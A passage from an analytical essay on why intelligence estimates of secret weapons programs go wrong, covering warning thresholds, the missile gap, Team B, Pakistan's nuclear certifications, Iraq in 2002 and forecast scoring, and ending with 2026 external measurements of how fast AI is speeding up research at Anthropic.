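A warning issued under this rule can easily mislead a reader who takes it as a forecast. Suppose an agency with a 10 percent threshold warns about 20 foreign programs over several years, and each has a 15 percent chance of being real. About three of them will exist. A minister who reads the warnings as forecasts will believe in all 20, and may then add a margin of safety without knowing that the analysts have already added one.

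The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a less interventionist foreign policy, compares worst-case warnings to telling beginners on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The person giving the warning isn't lying, but leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

### Equal skill, different mistakes

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers imagine two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable dictatorships from stable ones. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the other does the reverse.

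An invented example shows how different their records can look. The forecasters score 100 unstable countries and 100 stable ones for signs of trouble. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and unstable countries average only one standard deviation higher, so the groups overlap a great deal. The forecaster who fears misses sets the threshold for a warning half a standard deviation below the average for stable countries. The one who fears false alarms sets it one and a half standard deviations above that average.

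| Forecaster | Warnings | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears misses | 162 | 93 | 69 | 7 |
| Fears false alarms | 38 | 31 | 7 | 69 |

Each forecaster makes 76 mistakes. The one who fears misses behaves as if a miss were about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If it were nine times as bad, the same forecaster would warn about 96 of the stable countries and nearly all the unstable ones, and readers would learn almost nothing from a warning. Strong incentives are most harmful when the evidence is weak, as it usually is in estimates of secret programs.

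### Budgets and missile counts

The armed services' 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBMs ranged from 50 to 200, and the differences matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which flew the bombers and was building most of the American long-range missiles, gave the highest figure. A large Soviet force would help justify its budget. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

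The Cato Institute offers a general explanation for such exaggeration. Defense programs greatly benefit the organizations that run them but cost each taxpayer little. Few people outside those organizations have the means to find out where foreign missiles are, so the public gets most of its information about a threat from people who are paid to counter it.

Budgets may explain why some forecasts were higher than others, but they cannot explain why even the lowest was more than 12 times the four ICBMs the Soviets deployed. The lowest forecast came from the Army and Navy, which had little to gain from inflating it. The CIA had no missile force to pay for, yet its figure, 150, was closer to the Air Force's than to theirs. The services and the CIA shared assumptions about what the Soviets would choose to build, and these probably mattered more than anyone's budget. The pattern also does not show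 that officers knowingly shaded their figures. Air Force officers would have had to destroy the missiles in a war, and may sincerely have thought that missing some would be a worse error than overcounting.

Competition among interested parties helps most when at least one of them is close to the truth. Optimists about democracy hope that rival interests will correct one another. For example, if the Army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get more soldiers, the Air Force may object for fear of losing the money. In 1960 this rivalry did put some lower figures on the record, but a reader who split the difference between the highest and lowest would have expected 125 missiles.

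### Team B and the system nobody had seen

By the mid-1970s some critics thought American estimates had become too reassuring. The CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outside experts review the same evidence as the official analysts. The best-known group, Team B, examined Soviet strategic objectives under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia.

The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), explains in its introduction that the organizers deliberately chose members known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The members had twelve weeks to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. Nobody set up a team to argue that Soviet aims were more modest. The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that the team represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its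 effort criticizing old estimates. An institution that selects people this way can get a worst-case estimate without rewarding or punishing them.

One of the team's arguments concerned American missile submarines, which were hard to find in the open ocean. Navies mainly listened for submarines, but the Soviets were also studying ways to detect them without sound, such as by their magnetic field or wake. According to the official estimate of 1975, the Soviets had little chance of finding and tracking the American submarines within ten years.

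Team B reasoned that the Soviets badly wanted to neutralize these submarines, had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, and had made a major commitment to silent detection in the mid-1960s. The team therefore found it "difficult to understand" that no system was yet in service. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, and said they would deploy more in the next few years.

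Failing to find a deployed system should have made the team less confident that one existed. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the Soviets have deployed a system at 20 percent, and the chance that American intelligence would see signs of it at 50 percent. If it sees none, the probability of a deployed system falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. If there was no chance of seeing signs, the probability stays at 20 percent. It could rise only if American intelligence were more likely to find nothing when a system existed than when none did. Heavy spending was a reason to start with a higher probability, but finding no deployed system was not a reason to raise it further.

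Team B argued more convincingly on the same page that the estimators dismissed Soviet research on detecting submarines without sound as futile because American scientists had done little work on it. Analysts made a similar mistake when they overlooked Iraq's calutrons. The team was right that a firm ten-year forecast needed better evidence than the estimators had. But it went from saying that the estimators could not rule out a Soviet system to suggesting that one might already be at sea.

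The team also accused the official analysts of having their own incentives. It thought they sometimes played down the Soviet buildup because they knew what was at stake in arms control talks, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered them to. Some members blamed civilian agencies for softening the views of military intelligence. On submarines, the team wrote that readers might wonder whether the analysts wanted to protect the American submarine missile program. These suspicions were plausible, as was the suspicion that Team B had found what its organizers hoped for, but neither shows whether an estimate is right. Team B's defenders maintain in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) that some of the pitfalls it named, including mirror imaging and political pressure, still weaken American assessments.

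### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was one of the experts who briefed Team B. He had been watching a Soviet site south of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and believed the Soviets were developing a weapon there that would destroy missiles with a beam of charged particles. He failed to convince the rest of the government, retired in January 1977 and took his claim to the public. That May, an editorial in Aviation Week & Space Technology announced a Soviet breakthrough that might soon neutralize the entire American missile force.

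The site was actually for testing nuclear rocket engines. In these engines, a reactor heats hydrogen, which rushes out of the nozzle and pushes the rocket forward. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares the American observations with what visitors learned on a tour of the site in September 1992.

| What Americans observed | Beam-weapon explanation | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, reportedly with concrete walls ten feet thick | It housed a particle accelerator and its power sources | A building for testing reactors |
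| Steel segments for huge underground spheres | The spheres would store energy from explosions or generators | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Railroad tank cars of liquid hydrogen | It was for cryogenic pumping of the beam tubes | Propellant for the engines |
| Precise rings of sensors around the building | They tracked the beam or measured its impact | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | The Soviets were getting rid of energy from beam tests | Burning propellant from reactor tests |

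All of the observations were to be expected at a nuclear rocket site, but Keegan's supporters could also explain every one of them, which made their case look strong. Pike found no indication that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket at the time. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket program before the Soviets began testing, and nobody could see what the Soviets would use such an engine for.

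General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and a hawkish member of Team B, objected that one worst-case analysis may be right, but a conclusion that depends on a whole group of them never is. "Never" is an exaggeration, but if a conclusion requires five independent assumptions and each has a one in three chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 1 in 243.

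In 1977, President Carter, his defense secretary, the CIA and the acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency all rejected the claim of a breakthrough, but Pike thinks the uproar built political support for a large expansion of American work on beam weapons. The government began work on a powerful chemical laser in 1978, awarded contracts for a targeting system in 1979 and started a project on large optics in 1980. If Pike is right, an alarming estimate can bring in money even when officials do not believe it. The timing does not prove this, because Keegan had warned about particle beams but these projects were for lasers, which the government might have funded anyway.

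Pike blames a preference for worst-case estimates and the people whose programs stood to gain from them. His account is somewhat polemical, and his list of earlier episodes includes the "mine shaft gap", a joke from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. But he is fair about the difficulties. The Soviets timed their reactor tests for when American photographic satellites could not see the site. They had also used a reactor there in laser research, so Keegan was not completely wrong to connect the site with beam weapons. Some American reports of tests in 1976 still did not match the dates the Soviets gave.

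### After a miss

Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Throughout the cycle, the agency gets no better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

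The 2002 estimate on Iraq fits this description. It followed two misses, over Iraq's bomb program before 1991 and over the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agencies concluded that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) reports that the opening section contained 42 paragraphs in support of the main view. In a two-paragraph box at the end, the doubters wrote that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. A majority view normally takes up more space, but readers could not tell from the number of paragraphs how likely it was to be true.

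Official inquiries in Britain and the United States linked the false alarm to the earlier miss. Britain's Butler Review noticed in 2004 that analysts tended to overreact to previous errors, and that worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. The American WMD Commission reported in 2005 that analysts who remembered 1991 had in effect shifted the burden of proof and looked for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

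Some of this reaction was reasonable, because analysts had learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a large program and would lie about it. But inspectors had spent much of the 1990s dismantling that program, so the question in 2002 was whether Iraq had started again. Because Iraq had hidden a program before, a lack of evidence was less reassuring, but it still was not evidence of a program.

Political pressure is another possible cause. The WMD Commission found no sign that officials had forced analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons, though it thought the general climate had discouraged skepticism. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, distinguishes direct pressure, such as promising rewards for a particular conclusion, from tacit signals about which conclusions would be welcome. It is much harder for an inquiry to find out whether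 analysts guessed what their superiors wanted to hear than to ask whether anyone threatened them. Rovner argues that leaders committed to a controversial policy have strong reasons to want intelligence agencies' public support, because people assume that the agencies know secrets.

Older cases partly fit the cycle. Analysts misjudged when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, then overestimated its bomber and missile forces in the 1950s, and in 1961 made a forecast that proved too low. But they lowered their figures that year mainly because of satellite photographs, which were a much better reason than fear of criticism.

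Agencies can also respond to blame from both sides by becoming vague. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an analyst who writes that something "could" happen may mean 20 percent or 80 percent, so critics will find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. In their article, they invent an estimate that North Korea's new leaders could continue as before, become more aggressive or become more conciliatory. It would look wise whichever happened, but a policymaker would learn very little from it.

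### A certificate that kept aid flowing

In the 1980s the American government had a strong reason to want reassurance about Pakistan's nuclear program. It was supplying Afghan fighters against the Soviet army through Pakistan, and it gave Pakistan large amounts of aid in return. Congress worried that Pakistan was building a nuclear weapon, and in 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to make aid conditional on the administration certifying that Pakistan neither had one nor was developing one.

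The White House and its supporters won a weaker test, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. In July 1986, a $4 billion aid package depended on the next certification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

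The secret evidence about Pakistan's nuclear program was growing more alarming. In December 1985 an intelligence source claimed that Pakistan had produced an atomic weapon that October, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had heard similar reports, was trying to confirm it. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to a level high enough for one or more nuclear devices. He wrote that Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, "has lied to us again". A State Department briefing book the next month noted that Pakistan's enrichment plant, running at capacity, could make enough material for several devices a year, but the department still assessed that Pakistan did not have a device.

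Reagan (1986) certified on 27 October, in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device". A week later, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence reports of dramatic recent progress toward a weapon. Reagan (1987) and Bush (1989) later signed certifications with identical wording.

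The certificates may have been literally true. A country can have enough uranium for a bomb without having put one together, and the State Department was right to distinguish what the plant could make from what Pakistan possessed. But the distinction was also very convenient, because the amendment's test covered only the last step toward a weapon. Pakistan could get very close while the president kept issuing the same certificate.

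The threshold rule fits the administration's position, with the penalties reversed. Cutting off aid over a device that did not exist would have damaged the Afghan war effort at once, while certifying Pakistan when it had a device might cause trouble years later, or never. Officials who thought wrongly cutting off aid was nine times as harmful as wrongly certifying would have kept certifying until they were 90 percent sure that Pakistan had a device, and unconfirmed reports from human sources would not have been enough.

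Officials also had a reason to avoid hearing the truth. The Wilson Center's documents show they worried that if Pakistan told them what it was doing, they could no longer certify. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" the American government.

In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani citizen, for trying to buy special steel for uranium centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the resulting argument. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify Pakistan again that autumn. Adelman asked Reagan to delay certification to keep up the pressure. Reagan signed it on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez.

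These documents contain little sign that analysts softened their private judgments. Later that month, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's buying network could not exist without the government's "approval, protection, and funding". Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, said in NDTV's *We Knew F-16s Could Carry Nukes* that most people at the agency were uncomfortable with the certificates. In Pakistan's case, the reassurance came mostly from the president and senior officials, who chose which question to answer in public.

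A different law, the Solarz amendment, led to a franker result. It cut off aid to countries that illegally bought American material for nuclear weapons, but let the president waive the penalty for security reasons. In January 1988 Reagan invoked it over the Pervez case and then waived it, so he could accept the facts and still continue the aid. The Pressler amendment had no such waiver, so a president who wanted to keep sending aid had to certify that there was no device.

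In 1990 Bush could no longer certify Pakistan. Senator Larry Pressler recalled in the Congressional Record (1995) that Pakistan consequently did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States had less to lose by cutting off aid. The withdrawal probably contributed to the change but does not fully explain it, because Bush had certified Pakistan again almost eight months after the troops left. The evidence about Pakistan's program may also have changed.

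### When a 10 percent warning is right

Warning of an unlikely event can be right, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that an event's importance depends on both its probability and its consequences, and that analysts go wrong by neglecting either one. Analysts neglect probability when they give a worst-case estimate without saying how likely it is. An agency that studies only the most likely outcome neglects the consequences of less likely ones, and may overlook a terrorist attack or the collapse of a government.

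They show how a seemingly sensible way of judging analysts can cause the second kind of neglect. Suppose an analyst thinks a dictator has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year. If managers count correct predictions, the analyst should predict survival, for an expected score of 0.6. If managers instead award points equal to the probability the analyst gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer of 60 and 40 percent has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while claiming that survival is certain has an expected score of 0.6. Under either system, the analyst does better to ignore the 40 percent chance that the dictator will fall.

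So a low threshold for warnings is reasonable, not biased, if M and F reflect the harm the two errors would do to the country. The threshold becomes a problem when they reflect only the harm to the analyst or the agency, which may be very different. For example, an agency that gets a larger budget after a false alarm has a negative F, so under the formula it should warn about everything.

Even with the right costs, one warning threshold cannot suit every decision. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy has a weapon that would cause 20 billion dollars of damage. A defense that costs 1 billion and would prevent all the damage is worth buying at any probability above 5 percent, so the government should buy it. An equally effective preventive attack that costs 10 billion is worthwhile only above 50 percent. A minister who is told "10 percent" can make both decisions correctly, but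 one who receives only a warning may launch the attack as well as buy the defense.

Tetlock and Mellers therefore want analysts to estimate probabilities and elected leaders to decide how much risk to accept. They mention the journalist Ron Suskind's account that Vice President Dick Cheney thought even a 1 percent chance of missing Iraqi weapons was intolerable. Holding that view means judging a miss to be at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They think leaders who make that judgment should defend it in public and not press analysts for a higher probability.

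Few politicians would want to say in public how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one radiological bomb attack on an American city. If they refuse to accept any risk of a miss, they are in effect telling the agencies to warn about everything. Tetlock and Mellers concede that farsighted politicians may prefer the present arrangement, in which they can leave this trade-off unstated and blame the agencies afterwards.

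## Are these causes of error or labels applied afterwards?

People who study intelligence failures usually start with an estimate that turned out wrong and look for the mistake behind it. They tend to find mirror imaging, a capacity figure that someone mistook for a forecast, or an agency with a reason to sound alarmed. But analysts may have reasoned the same way when they were right. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) quotes Kristan Wheaton, who compares studying only the failures to a football coach watching film only of the games the team lost.

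In an invented example, an agency makes 200 estimates and gets 20 wrong. Its analysts mirror-imaged in 18 of those 20. Nobody has checked how often they did so in the 180 correct estimates, so the agency can't tell whether the habit made errors more likely.

| | If the habit was equally common in correct estimates | If it was rarer in correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates with mirror imaging | 162 of 180 | 60 of 180 |
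| Errors among estimates with mirror imaging | 18 of 180 (10%) | 18 of 78 (23%) |
| Errors among estimates without it | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 122 (2%) |

If mirror imaging was as common in the correct estimates as in the 20 failures, there is no sign that it caused any of the errors. A reviewer who read only the failures would still blame it, because they would have no correct estimates to compare them with.

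Analysts sometimes get the right answer this way, as when they drew partly on American missile experience to estimate the date of the first Soviet satellite. Jack Davis argues in Bruce that an expert's settled view of how a country works regularly produces satisfactory judgments, because events usually keep moving in the same direction. The same view makes experts slow to notice when events change direction. One senior analyst who had misjudged Eastern Europe in 1989 saw a nearly perfect correlation between how much colleagues knew and how long they took to grasp what was happening.

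Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. Davis reports that before the 1973 war, the chairman of the committee responsible for warnings was twice ready to issue one but deferred both times to the CIA's Middle East experts. The experts look blinkered in this story, but there may have been many other times when a worried generalist deferred to the experts and no war came, and people have little reason to retell those.

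Once critics know the outcome, they can easily find a label that fits it. Houghton called General Groves's forecast of 20 years for the Soviet bomb mirror imaging. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) applies the same term to the missile gap, because analysts extrapolated Soviet missile production from what American industry could do. If mirror imaging can account for both Groves greatly underestimating Soviet speed and the missile analysts greatly overestimating it, the term alone does not explain why an estimate erred in one direction rather than the other.

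### Ten years of low estimates

After the missile gap, many critics of American defense policy believed that officials habitually exaggerated Soviet strength. To test this belief in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter searched the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 for long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. He found 51 that he could compare with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the prediction was too low.

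| Weapon | Predictions | Middle of range ÷ actual number | Top of range ÷ actual number | Times the top exceeded the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2 |

The middle of the range was too high only twice in 51 predictions. Even these ratios overstate the accuracy of the missile predictions, because they include launchers the Soviets had already built or started. Beyond those, the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the middle of the range implied.

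The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be. They came from only two Secretaries, and many covered the same weapons in overlapping years, so one wrong belief about Soviet plans could make dozens of them wrong. At least one early prediction was good. The range predicted in February 1962 for mid-1967 was 350 to 650 ICBMs, and the Soviets had about 570.

Still, Wohlstetter's data are evidence against the view that budget incentives always push estimates up. The Secretary used these figures to justify defense programs, and gave assurances that the top of the range was higher than the highest figure in the national intelligence estimates. But the figures were too low for most of a decade.

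Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missiles to underestimating them. He also blamed a popular American theory that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, since they could destroy the enemy's main cities. Americans assumed that the Soviets agreed and would stop building at about that number. This is also mirror imaging, but here it produced underestimates. Wohlstetter added that the missile gap had concerned only ICBMs. Over the same period, American officials underestimated the number of shorter-range launchers the Soviets would have by 1963, and that error was about as large as their overestimate of ICBMs.

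The journal Foreign Policy printed several replies alongside the second part of Wohlstetter's article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that hardly anyone believed in the "invariable" overestimation he was attacking. They also thought he had counted the wrong thing, because a missile's threat depends on its accuracy and how many separately aimed warheads it carries. Officials had been too alarmed on those points. In 1970 the Secretary of Defense said the Soviets could have missiles with such warheads by mid-1971, but they first deployed such a missile in 1974, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

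Paul Nitze, another respondent, recalled an estimate from the early 1960s that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range anti-missile interceptors. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones that Americans could identify. Nitze thought the estimate had helped to make itself wrong, because the United States responded to it by putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviets then abandoned defenses that would no longer have worked. A forecast can fail this way even if its reasoning was sound.

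An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's thesis, arguing that Soviet strength had rarely exceeded the official "worst case". Wohlstetter's figures contradict this for missile launchers and bombers in the 1960s, when the Soviets exceeded the top of the range in 42 of 51 cases. The claim is better supported for missile defenses and for the 1970s. Podvig concludes that Americans seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force in the 1970s. Some projections gave it 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, at a time when the Soviets were adding about 500 a year.

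Halperin and Stone suggested a pattern that fits more of the record than a constant tendency to overestimate or underestimate, though it too is a label applied afterwards. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could develop a new weapon, then too quick to assume that they would mass-produce it, and finally surprised at how long production went on. Their list of surprises includes Sputnik, which analysts had largely expected, but the pattern does fit the atomic bomb, the bomber gap and the ICBMs.

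### How often are analysts right?

A full record of estimates, good and bad, would show how unusual the famous failures are. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, American intelligence agencies have never systematically kept one. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, thought that scoring nearly 20 years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a few people could keep up if they scored judgments as they were made. Even for nuclear estimates alone, research has not settled whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. *Weapons grade*, by Koch, describes work by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. According to its abstract, *Misunderestimation* (2006) finds that American estimates were too high for some countries and too low for others, but that paper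 is a study of failures.

Judging accuracy also raises problems that more staff would not solve. An analyst who calls an event likely is not necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen, so accuracy has to be judged over many forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. But scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Nobody can expect to average better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. Anyone who knows the odds can expect to average about 0.07 when predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace.

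One Canadian government unit did record probabilities in the internal versions of its reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes. The average Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored worse, at 0.24.

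The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, since a forecast of 75 percent should have been closer to 90 percent to match what happened. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those that used only "could" or "might", but calculated that including either group would have raised the score to no more than 0.10.

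Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspect that many of the questions were easy. The analysts scored almost perfectly on more than half of them. Almost all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and experts rated their difficulty afterwards. A Brier score also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst could have an excellent average despite failing to foresee a world war.

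The time range matters most for secret programs. In 1949 American analysts were trying to date a bomb they thought was four years away, and some of Wohlstetter's predictions looked more than five years ahead. The Canadian result is therefore weak evidence of how well analysts can date weapons, but it does make it unlikely that their ordinary habits of reasoning ruin most of what they write.

The anthropologist Rob Johnston studied those habits for the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), conducting 489 interviews and watching American analysts at work. One analyst said that after receiving a question, "the first thing I do is to read up on the analytic line", meaning what the agency had already published. Analysts then tended to look for new evidence that fitted the old conclusion, partly because they feared the agency would look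 incompetent if it changed its position.

Johnston saw this habit in everyday work, so hindsight about a famous failure cannot explain the finding. But he also thought existing reports were very often accurate, and that intelligence analysts probably err about as often as people in other complex fields, such as financial market analysis. He had no comparison group of analysts who worked differently. His study is good evidence that the habit is common, but not that it causes many errors.

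A forecasting tournament described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* provides better evidence that reasoning habits affect accuracy. Its 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and some people were consistently better than others. Open-mindedness and training in probability were among the best predictors of accuracy. Since everyone could try the same questions, the tournament allowed a much fairer comparison than a collection of failures does.

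### Three tests

Nobody can rerun 1949 with different analysts, but three tests can help to distinguish a cause from a label.

- Someone wrote the assumption down before the event. Otherwise the critic may have supplied it.
- People who had the same evidence but did not make the assumption did better. If they did just as badly, the evidence may have been too poor for anyone.
- The error ran in the direction that the assumption predicts.

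| Suspected cause | Written down beforehand? | Did people without it do better? | Error in the predicted direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb: belief that the Soviets would need as long as the Americans had | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet bomb: belief that the Soviets were short of uranium | Yes | No good comparison | Yes |
| Missile gap: belief that the Soviets would build as fast as they could | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
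| Iraq in 2002: fear of missing a weapons program again | No | Unclear | Yes |

Mirror imaging is a poor explanation for the error in predicting the date of the Soviet bomb. Applying the American timetable to the Soviets would have given nearly the right date, and Groves, who expected them to be much slower, was much further off. The belief that the Soviets were short of uranium is a more likely cause, but the British shared that belief and still predicted an earlier date, so it probably does not account for the whole error.

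Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* offers a different explanation. As Jackson summarizes it in *Book Review Roundtable*, American atomic intelligence succeeded against wartime Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had the same control. Houghton is right to compare a failure with a success, but the two cases differed in more than organization, since very little scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

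The missile gap is the strongest case for treating these as causes of error. In 1958 analysts wrote that the Soviets wanted a sizeable force as early as practicable. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", recalled in his reply to Wohlstetter that analysts then gradually shifted from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they meant to build. By his account, about 70 percent no longer feared a gap by October 1960, while the rest still did. Both groups were working from much the same incomplete U-2 photographs, and the 70 percent were right. This is one man's recollection. Even the lowest official forecast that year was far too high, so dropping the assumption that the Soviets would build as much as they could helped only somewhat.

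The Strategy Bridge's version, in which analysts overrated Soviet industry by assuming it resembled American industry, is less convincing because the Soviets built hundreds of launchers for shorter-range missiles in those same years.

Iraq is the hardest case to judge, because people seldom write down that they are afraid of being blamed. The official inquiries inferred that fear later from how analysts had treated missing evidence. The officials who dissented in 2002 did better, but they worked in the same government and had seen the same earlier failures, so they may have been just as afraid of another miss.

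The direction of the error fits a fear of missing something, but it also fits an explanation that involves no bias. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* quotes Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case, as calling the agencies' interpretation of Saddam Hussein's behavior "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Jervis doubts that harder questions from policymakers would have changed the estimate substantially. On this view, the analysts drew a reasonable but false inference, and their main fault was presenting it with too much certainty. The dissent supports that criticism because it shows that the evidence left some well-informed people unconvinced.

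## What do the 2026 disclosures show about research speed inside AI developers?

In late 2026 outsiders got measurements taken inside AI developers, a kind of evidence that intelligence analysts rarely have while a secret program is still running. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models on 22 November, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December. All three disclosures suggest that progress sped up, but by very different amounts, and most of the evidence about the cause is still secret.

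### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

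METR studied records of the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR did get their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put them on the same timeline as the released models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks with gradable results, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

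METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI was mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

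### Twice as fast as when?

METR's baseline covered nineteen months, but news reports and commentators described it differently. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as "a year ago". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared the year from October 2025 with "the previous twelve months".

AP's version is the more misleading one. METR compared the average rates before and after October 2025. On that comparison, Anthropic was already moving at the new pace in November 2025, a year before the AP report. Someone who read only AP would probably think research kept accelerating throughout 2026. It may have, but a ratio of two averages cannot show that.

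The baseline also affects whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company already has. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and twice the average rate over a period that includes that stretch could be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

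### How firm is the factor of two?

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

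Assumptions about difficulty matter because nobody can measure a model's ability directly. Analysts infer it from the tasks the model solves, often with a formula like this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses a slightly more elaborate version of this rule for an index of mathematical ability. If last year's best model solved half of an easy set of tasks and this year's solves half of a hard set, the gain in ability equals the difference in difficulty between the two sets. But if old models fail almost every hard task and new models solve almost every easy one, it is hard to estimate that difference from the scores. The larger the difference an analyst assumes, the faster the progress they will find.

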